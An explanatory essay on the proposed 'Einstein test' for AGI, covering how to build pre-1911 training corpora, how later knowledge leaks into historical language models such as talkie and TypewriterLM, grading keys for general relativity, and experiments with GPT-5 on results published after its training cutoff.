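In May 2026, David Benrimoh, David Harel, Nace Mikus, Peter Stone and Ariel Rosenfeld published a protocol for the test in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. The protocol covers any discovery that changed how people understand nature, such as relativity, evolution or quantum mechanics.

Developers start by submitting the system's architecture, specification and training procedure to a testing team. They submit a design rather than a trained model because the model must learn only from material from before 1911. OpenAI's Astra is ineligible because its training data run to April 2026. Its developers could retrain the same design on pre-1911 texts, but that would produce a different model, probably a much weaker one, because far less text survives from that period. The Einstein test therefore can't directly check a claim that a finished commercial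 model is AGI.

Even a system's design can contain part of the answer. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built the Automated Mathematician, a program that reportedly rediscovered prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture. Djajadikerta explains in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* that many of the concepts it "discovered" were already implicit in how Lenat had written mathematics into the program. The engineers who submit a system to the Einstein test will all have heard of relativity, so the testing team needs to check whether the code contains ideas drawn from it.

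After the developers submit their design, an expert committee chooses a breakthrough that they haven't prepared for. The committee assembles a dataset of all the knowledge available before the breakthrough and none from after it. The system can train on this dataset and consult it during the test. The committee may also supply simulations of the physical world, for systems that learn by acting in one. These simulations need particular care in a test on gravity, because somebody has to program their physics. If simulated starlight bends correctly near the Sun, the simulator already contains the answer. If the simulator follows Newton's laws exactly, the system receives false evidence that Newton was right.

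Next, the testing team tells the system which unsolved problems scientists of the period faced. Benrimoh and colleagues warn against a "guiding hand", meaning guidance that draws attention to facts whose importance became clear only later. This is hard to avoid, even in their own example for special relativity, where they suggest asking the system to explain time dilation or the behaviour of light and electromagnetic waves. Nobody had measured time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks, by 1905. Physicists regard it as a fact largely because of special relativity, so asking about it reveals one of the theory's strangest results.

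While the system works, a team of experts acts as its research assistant. The experts supply the result of any experiment the system asks about, provided people of the period had that result or could have obtained it. Otherwise they reply that the experiment isn't feasible with the available apparatus. The system may then design its own approach, which the experts must have carried out. This could get expensive, but it makes the test closer to real science than an exam on a fixed set of papers.

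The run ends when the system says it has finished, asserts a wrong answer, or gives up. Einstein would have failed under this rule. *The Einstein Test*, by the blogger novawritesforall, points to the wrong paths Einstein took between 1905 and 1915, including the *Entwurf* ("outline") theory, which he published with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann in 1913. Its equations for gravity were wrong, and Einstein defended them for about two years before replacing them. A fairer rule would let a system withdraw an answer after finding a fault in it, as long as the experts haven't told it there is one.

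Finally, the committee verifies the answer and compares it with the historical discovery. To pass, the answer must be formally equivalent to the discovery or supersede it. Roughly, two theories are formally equivalent if a mathematician can translate the equations of each into those of the other, so that they give the same predictions.

Special relativity shows why comparing equations may not be enough. Physicists of the late nineteenth century believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether, but experiments failed to detect the Earth's motion through it. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shrink in the direction of travel, which would hide the motion. Einstein discarded the ether and assumed that the laws of physics are the same for all uniformly moving observers and that all of them measure the same speed of light. Djajadikerta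 notes that the two theories initially explained the known data about equally well. They also share their central equations, so a system that had reinvented Lorentz's theory might pass a test that compared only equations. The committee would have to decide beforehand whether an answer that keeps the ether counts.

Benrimoh and colleagues call their criterion clear and falsifiable, because a system either reproduces the breakthrough or does not. They deliberately leave the technical details to historians of science, AI experts and leading figures in each field. Those people would still have to settle:

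- how much time and computing power a system gets
- how to choose the experts and the breakthroughs
- how to compile the dataset and keep later knowledge out of it
- how to decide whether an answer reproduces the discovery
- how many breakthroughs, and of what kind, a system must reproduce to pass the test as a whole

The missing decisions matter. For example, a system with unlimited attempts might produce thousands of theories, one of them right, and the people who picked it out would deserve much of the credit.

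### A worked example: gravity in 1911

Take Hassabis's version, with a cutoff at the end of 1911 and general relativity as the target. By then, the main ingredients were in print:

- **Special relativity.** Einstein published it in 1905, and in 1908 Hermann Minkowski recast it as the geometry of a four-dimensional spacetime.
- **The equivalence principle.** In 1907 Einstein proposed that, within a small region, nobody can distinguish the effects of gravity from those of acceleration. A person in a closed lift can't tell whether it is standing on the Earth or accelerating through empty space.
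- **Einstein's 1911 paper on light and gravity.** It used the equivalence principle to predict that starlight bends as it passes the Sun.
- **Tensor calculus.** Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita had set out this mathematics, which can describe curved spaces of any dimension, around 1900.
- **Mercury's orbit.** The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves forward by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory can account for. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) As The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* recounts, astronomers had attributed the discrepancy to a hidden planet, which they named Vulcan.

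Nobody had yet put these together. The main missing idea was that gravity is the curvature of spacetime, which makes tensor calculus the right tool. Nobody had the field equations either, which state how matter and energy determine the curvature. Einstein published them in 1915, at the end of what *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes as a decade-long effort. The dataset would therefore cover several years of his progress on gravity, and the system would have to supply the last four years.

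### A numerical grading key

The 1911 paper is useful to a grader because its prediction for starlight was wrong by a factor of two. The prediction can be worked out by treating light as something that falls towards the Sun while travelling at speed c. Let the light pass the Sun's centre at a smallest distance R, and let x be the distance along the path from that closest point. The Sun's pull across the path is then GMR/(R² + x²)^(3/2), where G is the gravitational constant and M is the Sun's mass. Dividing this by c² gives the bending per unit of length, and adding it up along the whole path gives

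(GM/c²) ∫ R dx / (R² + x²)^(3/2) = 2GM/(c²R).

For light that just grazes the Sun, R is the Sun's radius, and the result is about 4.25 millionths of a radian, or roughly 0.875 arcseconds (usually quoted as 0.87). Einstein derived the same formula in 1911 by reasoning about how gravity affects clocks and the speed of light.

In the finished theory, gravity also curves the space the light travels through. This doubles the deflection to 4GM/(c²R), or about 1.75 arcseconds. As Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) recounts, Arthur Eddington, Frank Dyson and their colleagues checked this figure at a solar eclipse in 1919, and later observations with better instruments have confirmed it many times.

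A grader can therefore tell from a few numbers how far a system has got. The table includes the *Entwurf* theory because a system might stop there, as Einstein did for a while.

| Quantity | 1911 reasoning | *Entwurf* theory, 1913 | Finished theory, 1915 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bending of light grazing the Sun | 0.87 arcseconds | 0.87 arcseconds | 1.75 arcseconds |
| Extra movement of Mercury's orbit per century | no prediction | 18 arcseconds | 43 arcseconds |
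| Slowing of clocks at the Sun's surface | 2 parts in a million | 2 parts in a million | 2 parts in a million |

The clocks can't distinguish the three stages, since all three give the same figure. Mercury's orbit can mislead a grader, because the system will have read the figure of 43 arcseconds in its dataset and could adjust a theory until it fits. It could even have read the right formula, which Paul Gerber, a German schoolteacher, published in 1898 with a derivation that physicists later rejected. Science 2.0 stresses that Einstein's result was impressive because his theory gave the number without any adjustment. A grader can give credit for 43 arcseconds only after checking the derivation line by line.

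An answer of 0.87 arcseconds proves little either. The German astronomer Johann von Soldner had published a similar figure, 0.84, more than a century earlier, by treating light as a stream of Newtonian particles. Nobody had published the figure of 1.75 by 1911, so a system that derives it has gone beyond its sources. Its theory could still be wrong, however. In 1922 the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead proposed a rival theory of gravity that gives the same values for starlight and Mercury, so the committee should compare the field equations as well.

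The experts who supply experimental results could also give away the answer. Astronomers in 1911 could photograph stars near the Sun during an eclipse, and Einstein's paper urged them to do so. Rain ruined one attempt in 1912 and the outbreak of war ruined another in 1914, so he finished the theory without the measurement. The protocol would allow a system to request this measurement, because people of the period could have obtained it. A system that received a value near 1.75 would know that the 1911 prediction was wrong, which Einstein did not know. The testers can prevent this by making the system commit to a prediction before they release any eclipse data.

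### How the date, language and wording change the difficulty

A 1911 cutoff needs an exact date, because Einstein's paper on light and gravity appeared in September of that year. A cutoff at the start of the year excludes the paper and its suggestion that the path of starlight near the Sun is worth calculating. Moving the cutoff back to 1900, as Hassabis did on Fridman's podcast, also removes special relativity and the equivalence principle. Moving it forward to the end of 1913 includes the *Entwurf* theory, which already describes gravity using tensors, so the system would have to correct its field equations.

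The same thing happens with special relativity. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) proposes giving an AI all scientific data available up to 1905, whereas Hassabis chose a cutoff of 1901 for that theory. Lorentz's 1904 paper, published between those dates, contains the central equations in nearly their final form. A system with the 1905 cutoff mostly has to reinterpret them, while one with the 1901 cutoff has to work from older, less developed versions. A tester who includes 1905 also has to remove Einstein's own paper from that year.

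The choice of languages matters because physicists published in several. Einstein wrote his papers in German, and Ricci-Curbastro and Levi-Civita published their account of tensor calculus in French. A dataset of English texts from before 1912 would include Maxwell's electromagnetism and the anomaly in Mercury's orbit but very little of the rest, so the system would have to reinvent much of what Einstein could look up. Translations would help, but later translators know about general relativity and may use later vocabulary or add explanatory notes. A modern translation model has also been trained on texts about general relativity. If the tester has to use translations, a historian should compare them with the originals.

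The wording of the question probably makes the biggest difference. The most open version is "What, if anything, is wrong with current physics?" Asking for an explanation of Mercury's orbit already shows the system which of many unsolved problems to work on. A third version might give it the assumption that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable and the idea of describing gravity as curved spacetime, leaving it to find the law that governs the curvature. The mathematics would still be hard, but the question would already contain Einstein's most original steps. According to The Decoder, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind doubts that language models can make such steps but concedes that one could probably derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions.

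A question can give away much of the answer even if every fact in it is historically correct. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) summarizes Einstein's starting points as the constant speed of light, Maxwell's theory, the equivalence principle and Mercury's anomaly. All four were in print by 1911, but no physicist of the time would have picked out exactly those four as the key to gravity. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests supplying only observations from before relativity "plus consistency constraints", and says an experiment called Machina Mirabilis recently attempted this. The constraints could also give away too much, because whoever selects them knows which ones turned out to matter.

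Another approach is to disguise the discovery. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, rewrites landmark discoveries as conceptual puzzles without their technical terms, so that a model can't recognize them by their vocabulary. This makes recall harder, but the puzzle's writer still knows the solution and decides which details to include. A tester could instead give fresh copies of the same system several versions of the question, ranging from very open to very detailed, and report the most open version that led to the right theory. This would show how much of the discovery the system made itself, which a single pass or fail can't do.

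### Choosing the target with hindsight

The choice of target also gives away information, because the committee has selected a case in which a radical new theory was right and had a compact mathematical form. Djajadikerta observes that nobody has a clear way to pick a winning theory without hindsight. J. J. Thomson's "plum pudding" model of the atom, with electrons scattered through a sphere of positive charge, was wrong even though it was simple and matched what physicists knew at the time.

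If every target is a famous revolution, a system that rejects established physics whenever it can will look more insightful than it is. In the 1840s, Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off its predicted path, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where he had said it would be. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan didn't exist, and explaining the orbit took a new theory of gravity. A system that gives the same answer in both cases, whether it rejects Newton or adds a planet, has shown only a preference for that kind of answer. The committee should therefore include discoveries like Neptune, where the existing theory was right, and perhaps false alarms such as N-rays, a nonexistent form of radiation that French physicists reported in 1903.

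Some scientific revolutions make poor targets because the record lacks the necessary observations. In the mid-nineteenth century, William Farr mapped cholera deaths across London and found that they fell with elevation. He attributed this to bad air collecting in low places, but the low districts were closer to the contaminated Thames. Djajadikerta argues that an AI trained on Farr's records could have predicted the next outbreak well but could not have derived a waterborne microbe, because nobody had recorded such a variable. A system would need to request microscopes and cultures, so the result would depend heavily on the experts who answer its requests. General relativity suits a test based on documents because Einstein could develop it from published results and a great deal of thought, but that also makes it an unusual example of scientific discovery.

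*Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes a system that reads literature published up to a chosen date and generates research questions, which the researchers score by what the field did over the next five years. This is closer to Wolf's idea of testing whether a model asks the right questions. It doesn't require choosing a famous success, and it works for ordinary science as well as for revolutions. But it rewards a system for anticipating what researchers will take up, which is different from being right. For example, a system that read the new papers on tensor calculus in 1900 and asked whether this mathematics could describe gravity would have scored nothing by 1905.

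## What models trained only on old texts have shown

Finished commercial models can't take the Einstein test, so a developer has to train a new model only on texts from before the cutoff. Several groups have trained such models in the past few years, most of them to study history or language. One experiment tested a model on the physics itself.

### Physics from nineteenth-century texts

In April 2026 Michael Hla published Machina Mirabilis, an attempt to get later physics out of a model that had read only older texts. His model, GPT-1900, has 3.3 billion parameters, or weights, and was trained on about 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text, filtered to keep out later material. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* describes the experiment as an attempt at Hassabis's 1911 test. The earlier cutoff makes the test harder.

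Hla then gave the model four physics problems, but he included in his prompts the contradiction that a new theory had to resolve. For special relativity, such a prompt might contrast the accepted theory of light with the failure to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. That is a big hint, because it singles out one of many unsolved problems.

Telling a model that there is a contradiction would give away even more in a test on general relativity. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models lack a mechanism for generating new explanatory hypotheses, and uses Einstein's theory of gravity as his case study. These models learn from the gap between a prediction and the actual outcome. According to The Decoder, Zahavy thinks Einstein had almost no such gap to work from, because Newton's physics had passed very precise tests and astronomers had proposed a hidden planet to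 explain Mercury's orbit. A prompt that mentions a contradiction creates that gap artificially.

Hla's model was also trained using a modern language model as a judge, and an algorithm rewarded the answers that the judge rated highly. A modern judge was itself trained on texts about relativity and quantum mechanics. Its ratings can therefore steer a model towards the right answer, much as the people around Clever Hans cued the horse, even if the model's own training texts include no later documents.

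Hla reported partial successes and drew only cautious conclusions from them. This seems right, because nobody can tell how much of a partly correct answer came from the old texts and how much from the prompt or the judge.

The failures are just as hard to interpret. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, gave GPT-1900 the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Before any fine-tuning, it got 23.9 percent right on the harder part, where guessing among four options would get about 25 percent. A model at that level was unlikely to reform mechanics, so its failure is very little evidence of what a more capable model could do with the same texts.

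### A larger model with a later cutoff

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. It is about four times as large as Hla's model and was trained on about twelve times as much text. They set the cutoff at the end of 1930 because American copyright has expired on works up to that date. When they announced the model in April 2026, it was the largest historical-cutoff model they knew of.

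Talkie can't be used for the best-known Einstein test, because English books and newspapers had discussed relativity for more than a decade by 1930. Levine and colleagues suggest later targets, including Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent on xerography, the process behind photocopiers. They also quote Hassabis's question about general relativity, but they report no attempt to have the model make any of these discoveries.

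Their closest experiment tested whether a model trained only on text from before digital computers could learn to program. It used HumanEval, a set of short Python programming exercises. Each prompt included some randomly chosen Python functions as examples. The model got 100 tries at each exercise and received credit if at least one worked.

Models trained on old text did far worse at programming than matching models trained on the web, which contains a lot of code, but they improved slowly and steadily with scale. All their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to an example. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the decoder. It copied the encoder and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

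Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. It may, but the scoring was generous. A model with a 1 percent chance of making the right edit on each try has a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 100 tries (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Swapping plus for minus is also one of the first changes anyone would try on that line. The result does show that a model can produce working code in a language almost certainly absent from its training texts. An Einstein test couldn't allow 100 tries so easily, because no automatic check can pick out the one good theory of gravity.

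Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin", a model with the same architecture and amount of computation, but trained on web text. This is the best control in any of these projects, because it separates the effect of the texts from that of the model's size. On average talkie did worse than its twin, but the gap shrank by roughly half when the researchers removed questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy, and the old texts hurt talkie most in factual knowledge.

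The researchers suspect that the rest of the gap comes from the subjects that old texts cover and from bad transcription. All of talkie's training data started on paper, and optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns scanned pages into text, makes many mistakes on old print. In controlled experiments, models trained on ordinary OCR text learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Correcting errors with simple search-and-replace rules raised this to about 70 percent.

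### How later knowledge gets in

Levine and colleagues call models like talkie "contamination-free by construction". That description is fair for a Python exercise but too strong for history, as their own examples show. Asked who was president of the United States in 1936, the model named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed some of his New Deal laws. The text of the announcement attributes this answer to an earlier version with 7 billion parameters, while a caption attributes it to the final model. Either way, the final model had also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

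The answer about Roosevelt was partly wrong, because it dated the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act to 1935 instead of 1933. Leaked knowledge can therefore look like a lucky guess or a half-formed idea, and a grader might describe a promising attempt at a new theory in the same way.

Asking a model directly may also fail to reveal a leak. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie, asked whether a second world war was coming, said no because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away." But the model had absorbed details of the Second World War, so a tester who asked only that question would have concluded that the cutoff had held.

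Some leaks come from wrong dates in a library's records, which can put a modern book among the old ones. Others come from old books with later additions. As The Decoder explains, a book from 1925 may have a new preface in its 1960 edition, and editors add footnotes and commentary long after an author's death. To catch such cases, Levine and colleagues built a classifier that looks for short runs of words typical of a later period. It classified whole documents, so it could easily have missed one late footnote in a long old book. They haven't said which documents were the source of the model's knowledge about Roosevelt.

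Luo and colleagues traced some of the leaks in their model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913, the closest so far to the date Hassabis proposed. The model contained the fact that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version contained information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The likely sources were two American serials, *Mineral Resources of the United States* and the *Journal of the House of Representatives*. The catalogue dated these by the year each series began, 1882 and 1789, so volumes from decades after the cutoff passed the date filter. The researchers have not traced a third leak, about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919, even though they built the corpus themselves.

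This mistake would invalidate an Einstein test. *Annalen der Physik*, the German journal that published Einstein's main papers on special and general relativity, began in the 1790s. If a tester dated every volume of the journal by the first, both theories would enter the training data as eighteenth-century texts. English discussion of them in *Nature*, which began in 1869, would also enter, misdated to that year.

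Modern text can also enter a corpus through transcription. *Jak zbudować historyczny model językowy odporny na anachronizmy?* (Wilkowski, 2026) gives the example of a corpus of London texts from 1800 to 1875 that contained the phrase "Digitized by Google", which later appeared in the output of a model trained on the corpus. The phrase is harmless in itself, but it shows that text added during scanning can reach the model.

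Newer OCR systems are a more serious danger because they use language models to interpret unclear print. Levine and colleagues found that these systems are more accurate than older ones but prone to inserting modern facts into the transcriptions. Using them to fix bad scans can therefore introduce knowledge that the cutoff was meant to exclude. The group is now developing an OCR system for old print.

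Very small amounts of leaked text can matter. Suppose a filter lets through just 0.001 percent of talkie's training data. That comes to

260,000,000,000 × 0.00001 = 2,600,000 tokens,

or roughly twenty books of 130,000 tokens each. Twenty modern gardening manuals would do no damage, but a single textbook on relativity might. Einstein's 1915 paper with the final field equations is only four pages long. If it amounts to about 2,600 tokens, it would make up one part in a hundred million of the data.

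A tester can't count on a model learning nothing from a text that appears only once in its training data. The texts that matter most for the test are also among the most likely to contain later additions. Publishers keep reprinting Maxwell and other classics of physics, and a modern introduction to Maxwell may well explain how his work led to relativity.

To estimate how much later information had leaked into models trained only on old texts, Luo and colleagues asked several of them about 1,744 events from 1700 to 2025. Under the more lenient of two marking schemes, the chat version of talkie gave correct extra information for 0.9 percent of the events after its cutoff, and the most leak-prone version of TypewriterLM did so for 0.6 percent.

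These low rates may understate the leakage, because the models also failed to recall much of what they were supposed to know. By the same marking, talkie was correct on 53.3 percent of the events before its cutoff and TypewriterLM on only 20.3 percent. If the models recalled leaked events as well as legitimate ones, the share of later events present in their data would be about 1.7 percent for talkie (0.9/53.3) and 3 percent for TypewriterLM (0.6/20.3). These estimates are rough. Some correct details may have been guesses, which would make the estimates too high, and a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents than a legitimate one, which would make them too low. Still, comparing the uncorrected rates would wrongly suggest that TypewriterLM's data were cleaner.

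### Fine-tuning brings in the present

A model trained only on old texts needs further training before it can be tested, even if every text is correctly dated. After its main training, a language model only continues the text it is given, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it on examples of questions and good answers. These examples usually come from a modern model, because texts from 1911 contain no dialogues with an AI assistant.

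Levine and colleagues tried to avoid this by making their first examples from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, dictionaries and encyclopedias of the period, but talkie still followed instructions poorly. They then had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers, which raised its average rating from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. Finally, they trained talkie on its conversations with the larger Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that a modern judge inevitably shapes the model's behaviour. After this process, the 7-billion-parameter version answered in numbered lists like those on a modern website.

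The judge's effect on style is easier to see, but its effect on content matters more for a test of discovery. If the judge rates explanations higher when they agree with modern science, the model learns to favor modern explanations on any question of physics, even though every sentence in its training texts is old.

Luo and colleagues used a stricter method, requiring every answer in their fine-tuning data to come from a document that predated the cutoff. Their program accepted an answer only if all its numbers appeared in the source passage and all its words could be derived from words in the passage or from a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Claude Opus wrote questions to go with the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them by hand. The researchers then trained their own historical model to write more questions, which gave them 287,860 question-answer pairs after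 a modern judge removed the incoherent ones.

The method keeps modern words out of the answers, but some modern influence remains because modern models ranked candidate answers and filtered the pairs. The method may also have made TypewriterLM less capable. Hla had fine-tuned GPT-1900 on answers that a modern model wrote freely. In a comparison on 376 general instructions, GPT-1900 beat the better version of TypewriterLM 53.5 to 46.5 percent, despite being less than half its size. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, may have favoured the more modern style, so TypewriterLM's real disadvantage could be smaller.

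A tester could skip fine-tuning. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trained models on Polish texts from before 1918, kept a base model that only continues text, and designed its evaluation around that. In an Einstein test, the tester could give the model the opening pages of a scientific paper in the style of 1911 and have it write the rest.

The disadvantage of a base model is that its knowledge is hard to extract. In Luo and colleagues' test of historical events, the base version of talkie gave the right year and a further correct detail for only 2.9 percent of the events before its cutoff, while the chat version did so for 34.5 percent. Scores on later events, under lenient grading, also rose after fine-tuning, from 0.3 to 0.9 percent. Either the leaked facts were already in the base model and fine-tuning made them easier to extract, or the modern models used in fine-tuning supplied some of them. The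 scores alone are not enough to tell which.

### The shortage of old text

In all these projects, an earlier cutoff leaves more discoveries to test but less text to learn from, which makes the model weaker. The table shows the base models that Luo and colleagues compared on school science questions, with two models trained on modern text for reference. GPT-2 XL is an OpenAI model from 2019, and Qwen3-4B is a small recent model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

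| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Training text | Easier science questions | Harder science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | about 22 billion tokens | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | modern web text | 50.8% | 28.2% |
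| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | modern text | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Among the historical models, those with later cutoffs score higher, but they also have more parameters and were trained on more text, so the table can't show which of the three matters most. Qwen3-4B's result suggests that parameter count isn't the only factor, because it easily outscores talkie with less than a third of the parameters.

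Building a bigger model on the same texts won't solve the problem. A common rule of thumb, from a 2022 DeepMind study known as Chinchilla, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, the 22 billion tokens behind GPT-1900 suit a model of about 1 billion parameters. Luo and colleagues got close to the recommended ratio by going through their corpus 2.59 times, for a total of about 140 billion tokens. Repetition lets a model learn more from the texts, but it can't supply facts missing from them.

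Little of this text is about physics. Library books from Harvard make up 97.7 percent of TypewriterLM's corpus. Some of them are scientific, but papers from the Royal Society of London, Britain's academy of sciences, account for only 0.13 percent of the corpus. TypewriterLM's corpus is in English, and talkie's mostly is too. Models exist for other languages, including Polish and classical Chinese (*Lüshi-1840*, 2026). A large corpus in German and French would be far more useful for an Einstein test on relativity.

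The models are weak even in knowledge of their own period. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark from September 2026, measures how well language models can represent the past. It reports scores on generated answers for the chat version of talkie, whose training text stops at 1930, and for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was trained on the modern internet. On period knowledge, talkie scored 22.6 and Gemini scored 98.2. Talkie did slightly better at writing text that could pass for the work of a person of the time, scoring 32.1 to Gemini's 27.4. Einstein knew the physics of his day thoroughly, and a candidate that doesn't will fail for reasons unrelated to originality.

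Some of the apparent weakness comes from the wording of the tests. In a benchmark called HellaSwag, a model has to choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Luo and colleagues had a modern model rewrite 2,048 of the questions in the prose of the 1800s, so that "baking cookies", for example, might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". GPT-1900's score rose from 32.3 to 36.0 percent and TypewriterLM's from 36.2 to 40.0, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2 to 54.0. Talkie scored 52.3 percent on the rewritten questions, almost level with Qwen. An Einstein test should therefore use the language of the period, or the candidate will lose points for not understanding modern English.

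The builders of talkie expect larger models to do better on the test, while Zahavy thinks the limit lies in the method. If a historical model of talkie's size fails, either explanation could be right.

Testers can narrow this down by first giving the candidate new physics problems at the level of a 1910 university examination, which need only Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's theory. A model that can't solve these has failed before it reaches the problem of gravity. If it solves them reliably but makes no progress on gravity, that would be real evidence for Zahavy's view. Testers could also run models of several sizes, as Levine and colleagues did with the programming exercises, to see whether the answers improve with size.

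Göttlich and fellow economic historians introduced the Ranke-4B family of models in 2025. Each model has 4 billion parameters. According to Luo and colleagues, the family's training data come to 80 billion tokens and its cutoffs range from 1913 to 1946. A tester could compare the earliest and latest models by giving them the same question about gravity. If only the 1946 model produced general relativity, the likely reason would be that the theory was in its training data. If neither did, the question might be too hard for any model of that size, even with the answer in its training data.

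In April 2026 Levine and colleagues were training a larger successor to talkie, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), and hoped to release it that summer. Studies from September and October 2026 still tested or cited the 13-billion-parameter talkie. The group's preliminary estimate is that its corpus could grow to well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be a much stronger candidate than any in the table, though still years behind the leading models of 2026. The estimate assumes the group's 1930 cutoff, and a tester who needs a 1911 cutoff would have to discard two of the best-documented decades in the corpus.

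The other way to get around the shortage of text is to use a recent cutoff. *SciTBERT* (2026) describes a family of models trained on papers, patents and web text up to the end of a chosen year, such as 2015. It dates each text by the latest time at which somebody could have produced it, a cautious rule that would also have caught the misdated serials. These models fill in missing words in passages of up to 512 tokens, so they can't write out a theory. A model that can write could be trained with the same kind of cutoff, on far more text than any model with a 1911 cutoff. But thousands of those texts would cover relativity, so the model would suit only Wolf's version of the test, which uses a recent discovery.

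## Testing on new, private or invented material

Testers can't choose what a leading model of 2026 was trained on, so they have to find material that isn't in its training data, which includes much of the internet. The candidates are results published after the training cutoff, problems whose answers nobody has published, and material that was invented for the test or is so obscure that hardly anyone has written about it.

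### Results published after the cutoff

Wolf suggested testing a model on a discovery too recent for its training data. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes a small experiment of this kind. On 20 August 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI tested whether GPT-5 could reproduce the main theorem of a new mathematics paper.

The paper is about gradient descent, a standard method of finding the lowest point of a function f by repeatedly stepping downhill. Each step follows the rule

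xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − η∇f(xₙ),

where ∇f(xₙ) is the slope at the current point and η sets the size of the step. For smooth, bowl-shaped functions, mathematicians have long known that the method works if η is below 2/L, where L measures how quickly the slope can change. The paper asked something new, which was when the successive steps bring smaller and smaller gains, or at least never larger ones. Its first version proved that this always happens if η is at most 1/L, and that it can fail if η is above 1.75/L. The second version closed the gap by proving the result for every η up to 1.75/L.

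Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version and asked it to improve the condition without adding any assumptions. After about 17 minutes, the model returned a proof that covers every η up to 1.5/L. If Dₖ is the gain at step k and gₖ is the slope there, the proof shows that

Dₖ − Dₖ₊₁ ≥ (3/(2L) − η) ‖gₖ₊₁ − gₖ‖².

The squared term can't be negative, so if η is at most 3/(2L), each gain is at least as large as the next. Bubeck checked the proof and read through the model's reasoning to make sure the model hadn't found the second version by searching the web.

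Bubeck describes GPT-5's result as about halfway to the final theorem. Numerically, it is two-thirds of the way (0.5 out of 0.75), but the human proof of the last part needed a clever weighting of several inequalities, while GPT-5's proof was a tidier variant of the argument it had been given. He thinks some experts could have found GPT-5's proof in hours and most in a few days.

This is good evidence against recall, because the model's proof differs from the published one and its result is not as strong. It is weaker evidence of independent discovery, because the first version of the paper supplied the question, a proof to build on and the value beyond which no improvement was possible, and Bubeck already knew that the condition could be improved. He adds that OpenAI's internal models later derived the full 1.75/L from the question alone after thinking for a few hours. That would be more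 impressive, but outsiders can't check whether those models' training data ended before the second version appeared.

Another experiment in the same collection shows how much a helpful questioner can contribute. Alex Lupsasca, a physicist at Vanderbilt University and OpenAI, had recently worked out the symmetries of an equation that describes waves around a rotating black hole. GPT-5 Pro had no access to his paper. When he asked it for the symmetries, it answered after five minutes that there were only trivial ones. In a new conversation, he first asked about the same equation without the black hole, which the model solved. He then repeated the original question, and it gave the right answer after another 18 minutes. A physicist who didn't know the answer might well have tried the simpler case too, but Lupsasca knew that it had the same kind of symmetry and that the model's first answer was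 wrong.

Unpublished laboratory results can serve the same purpose as new papers. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, reports that GPT-5 Pro correctly predicted that briefly exposing immune cells to a compound called 2-DG during their preparation would make them better at killing cancer cells. His laboratory had found this but not published it. A tester would need many such predictions, because a treatment can only help, harm or do nothing, so a guess is often right.

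The best-known case of this sort involved a more detailed hypothesis. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London study small genetic elements that spread between bacteria inside the shells of viruses. They spent about a decade investigating how the same elements had got into very different species of bacteria, and concluded that the elements attach themselves to the tails of many different viruses, which lets them enter many different hosts. In Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, Penadés explains that when Google asked his team to try its AI co-scientist, a group of cooperating AI agents built on the Gemini model, they gave it the question they had already answered. In 2024, the co-scientist took two days to produce a top-ranked hypothesis that matched theirs, which was still unpublished. The result became public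 in early 2025.

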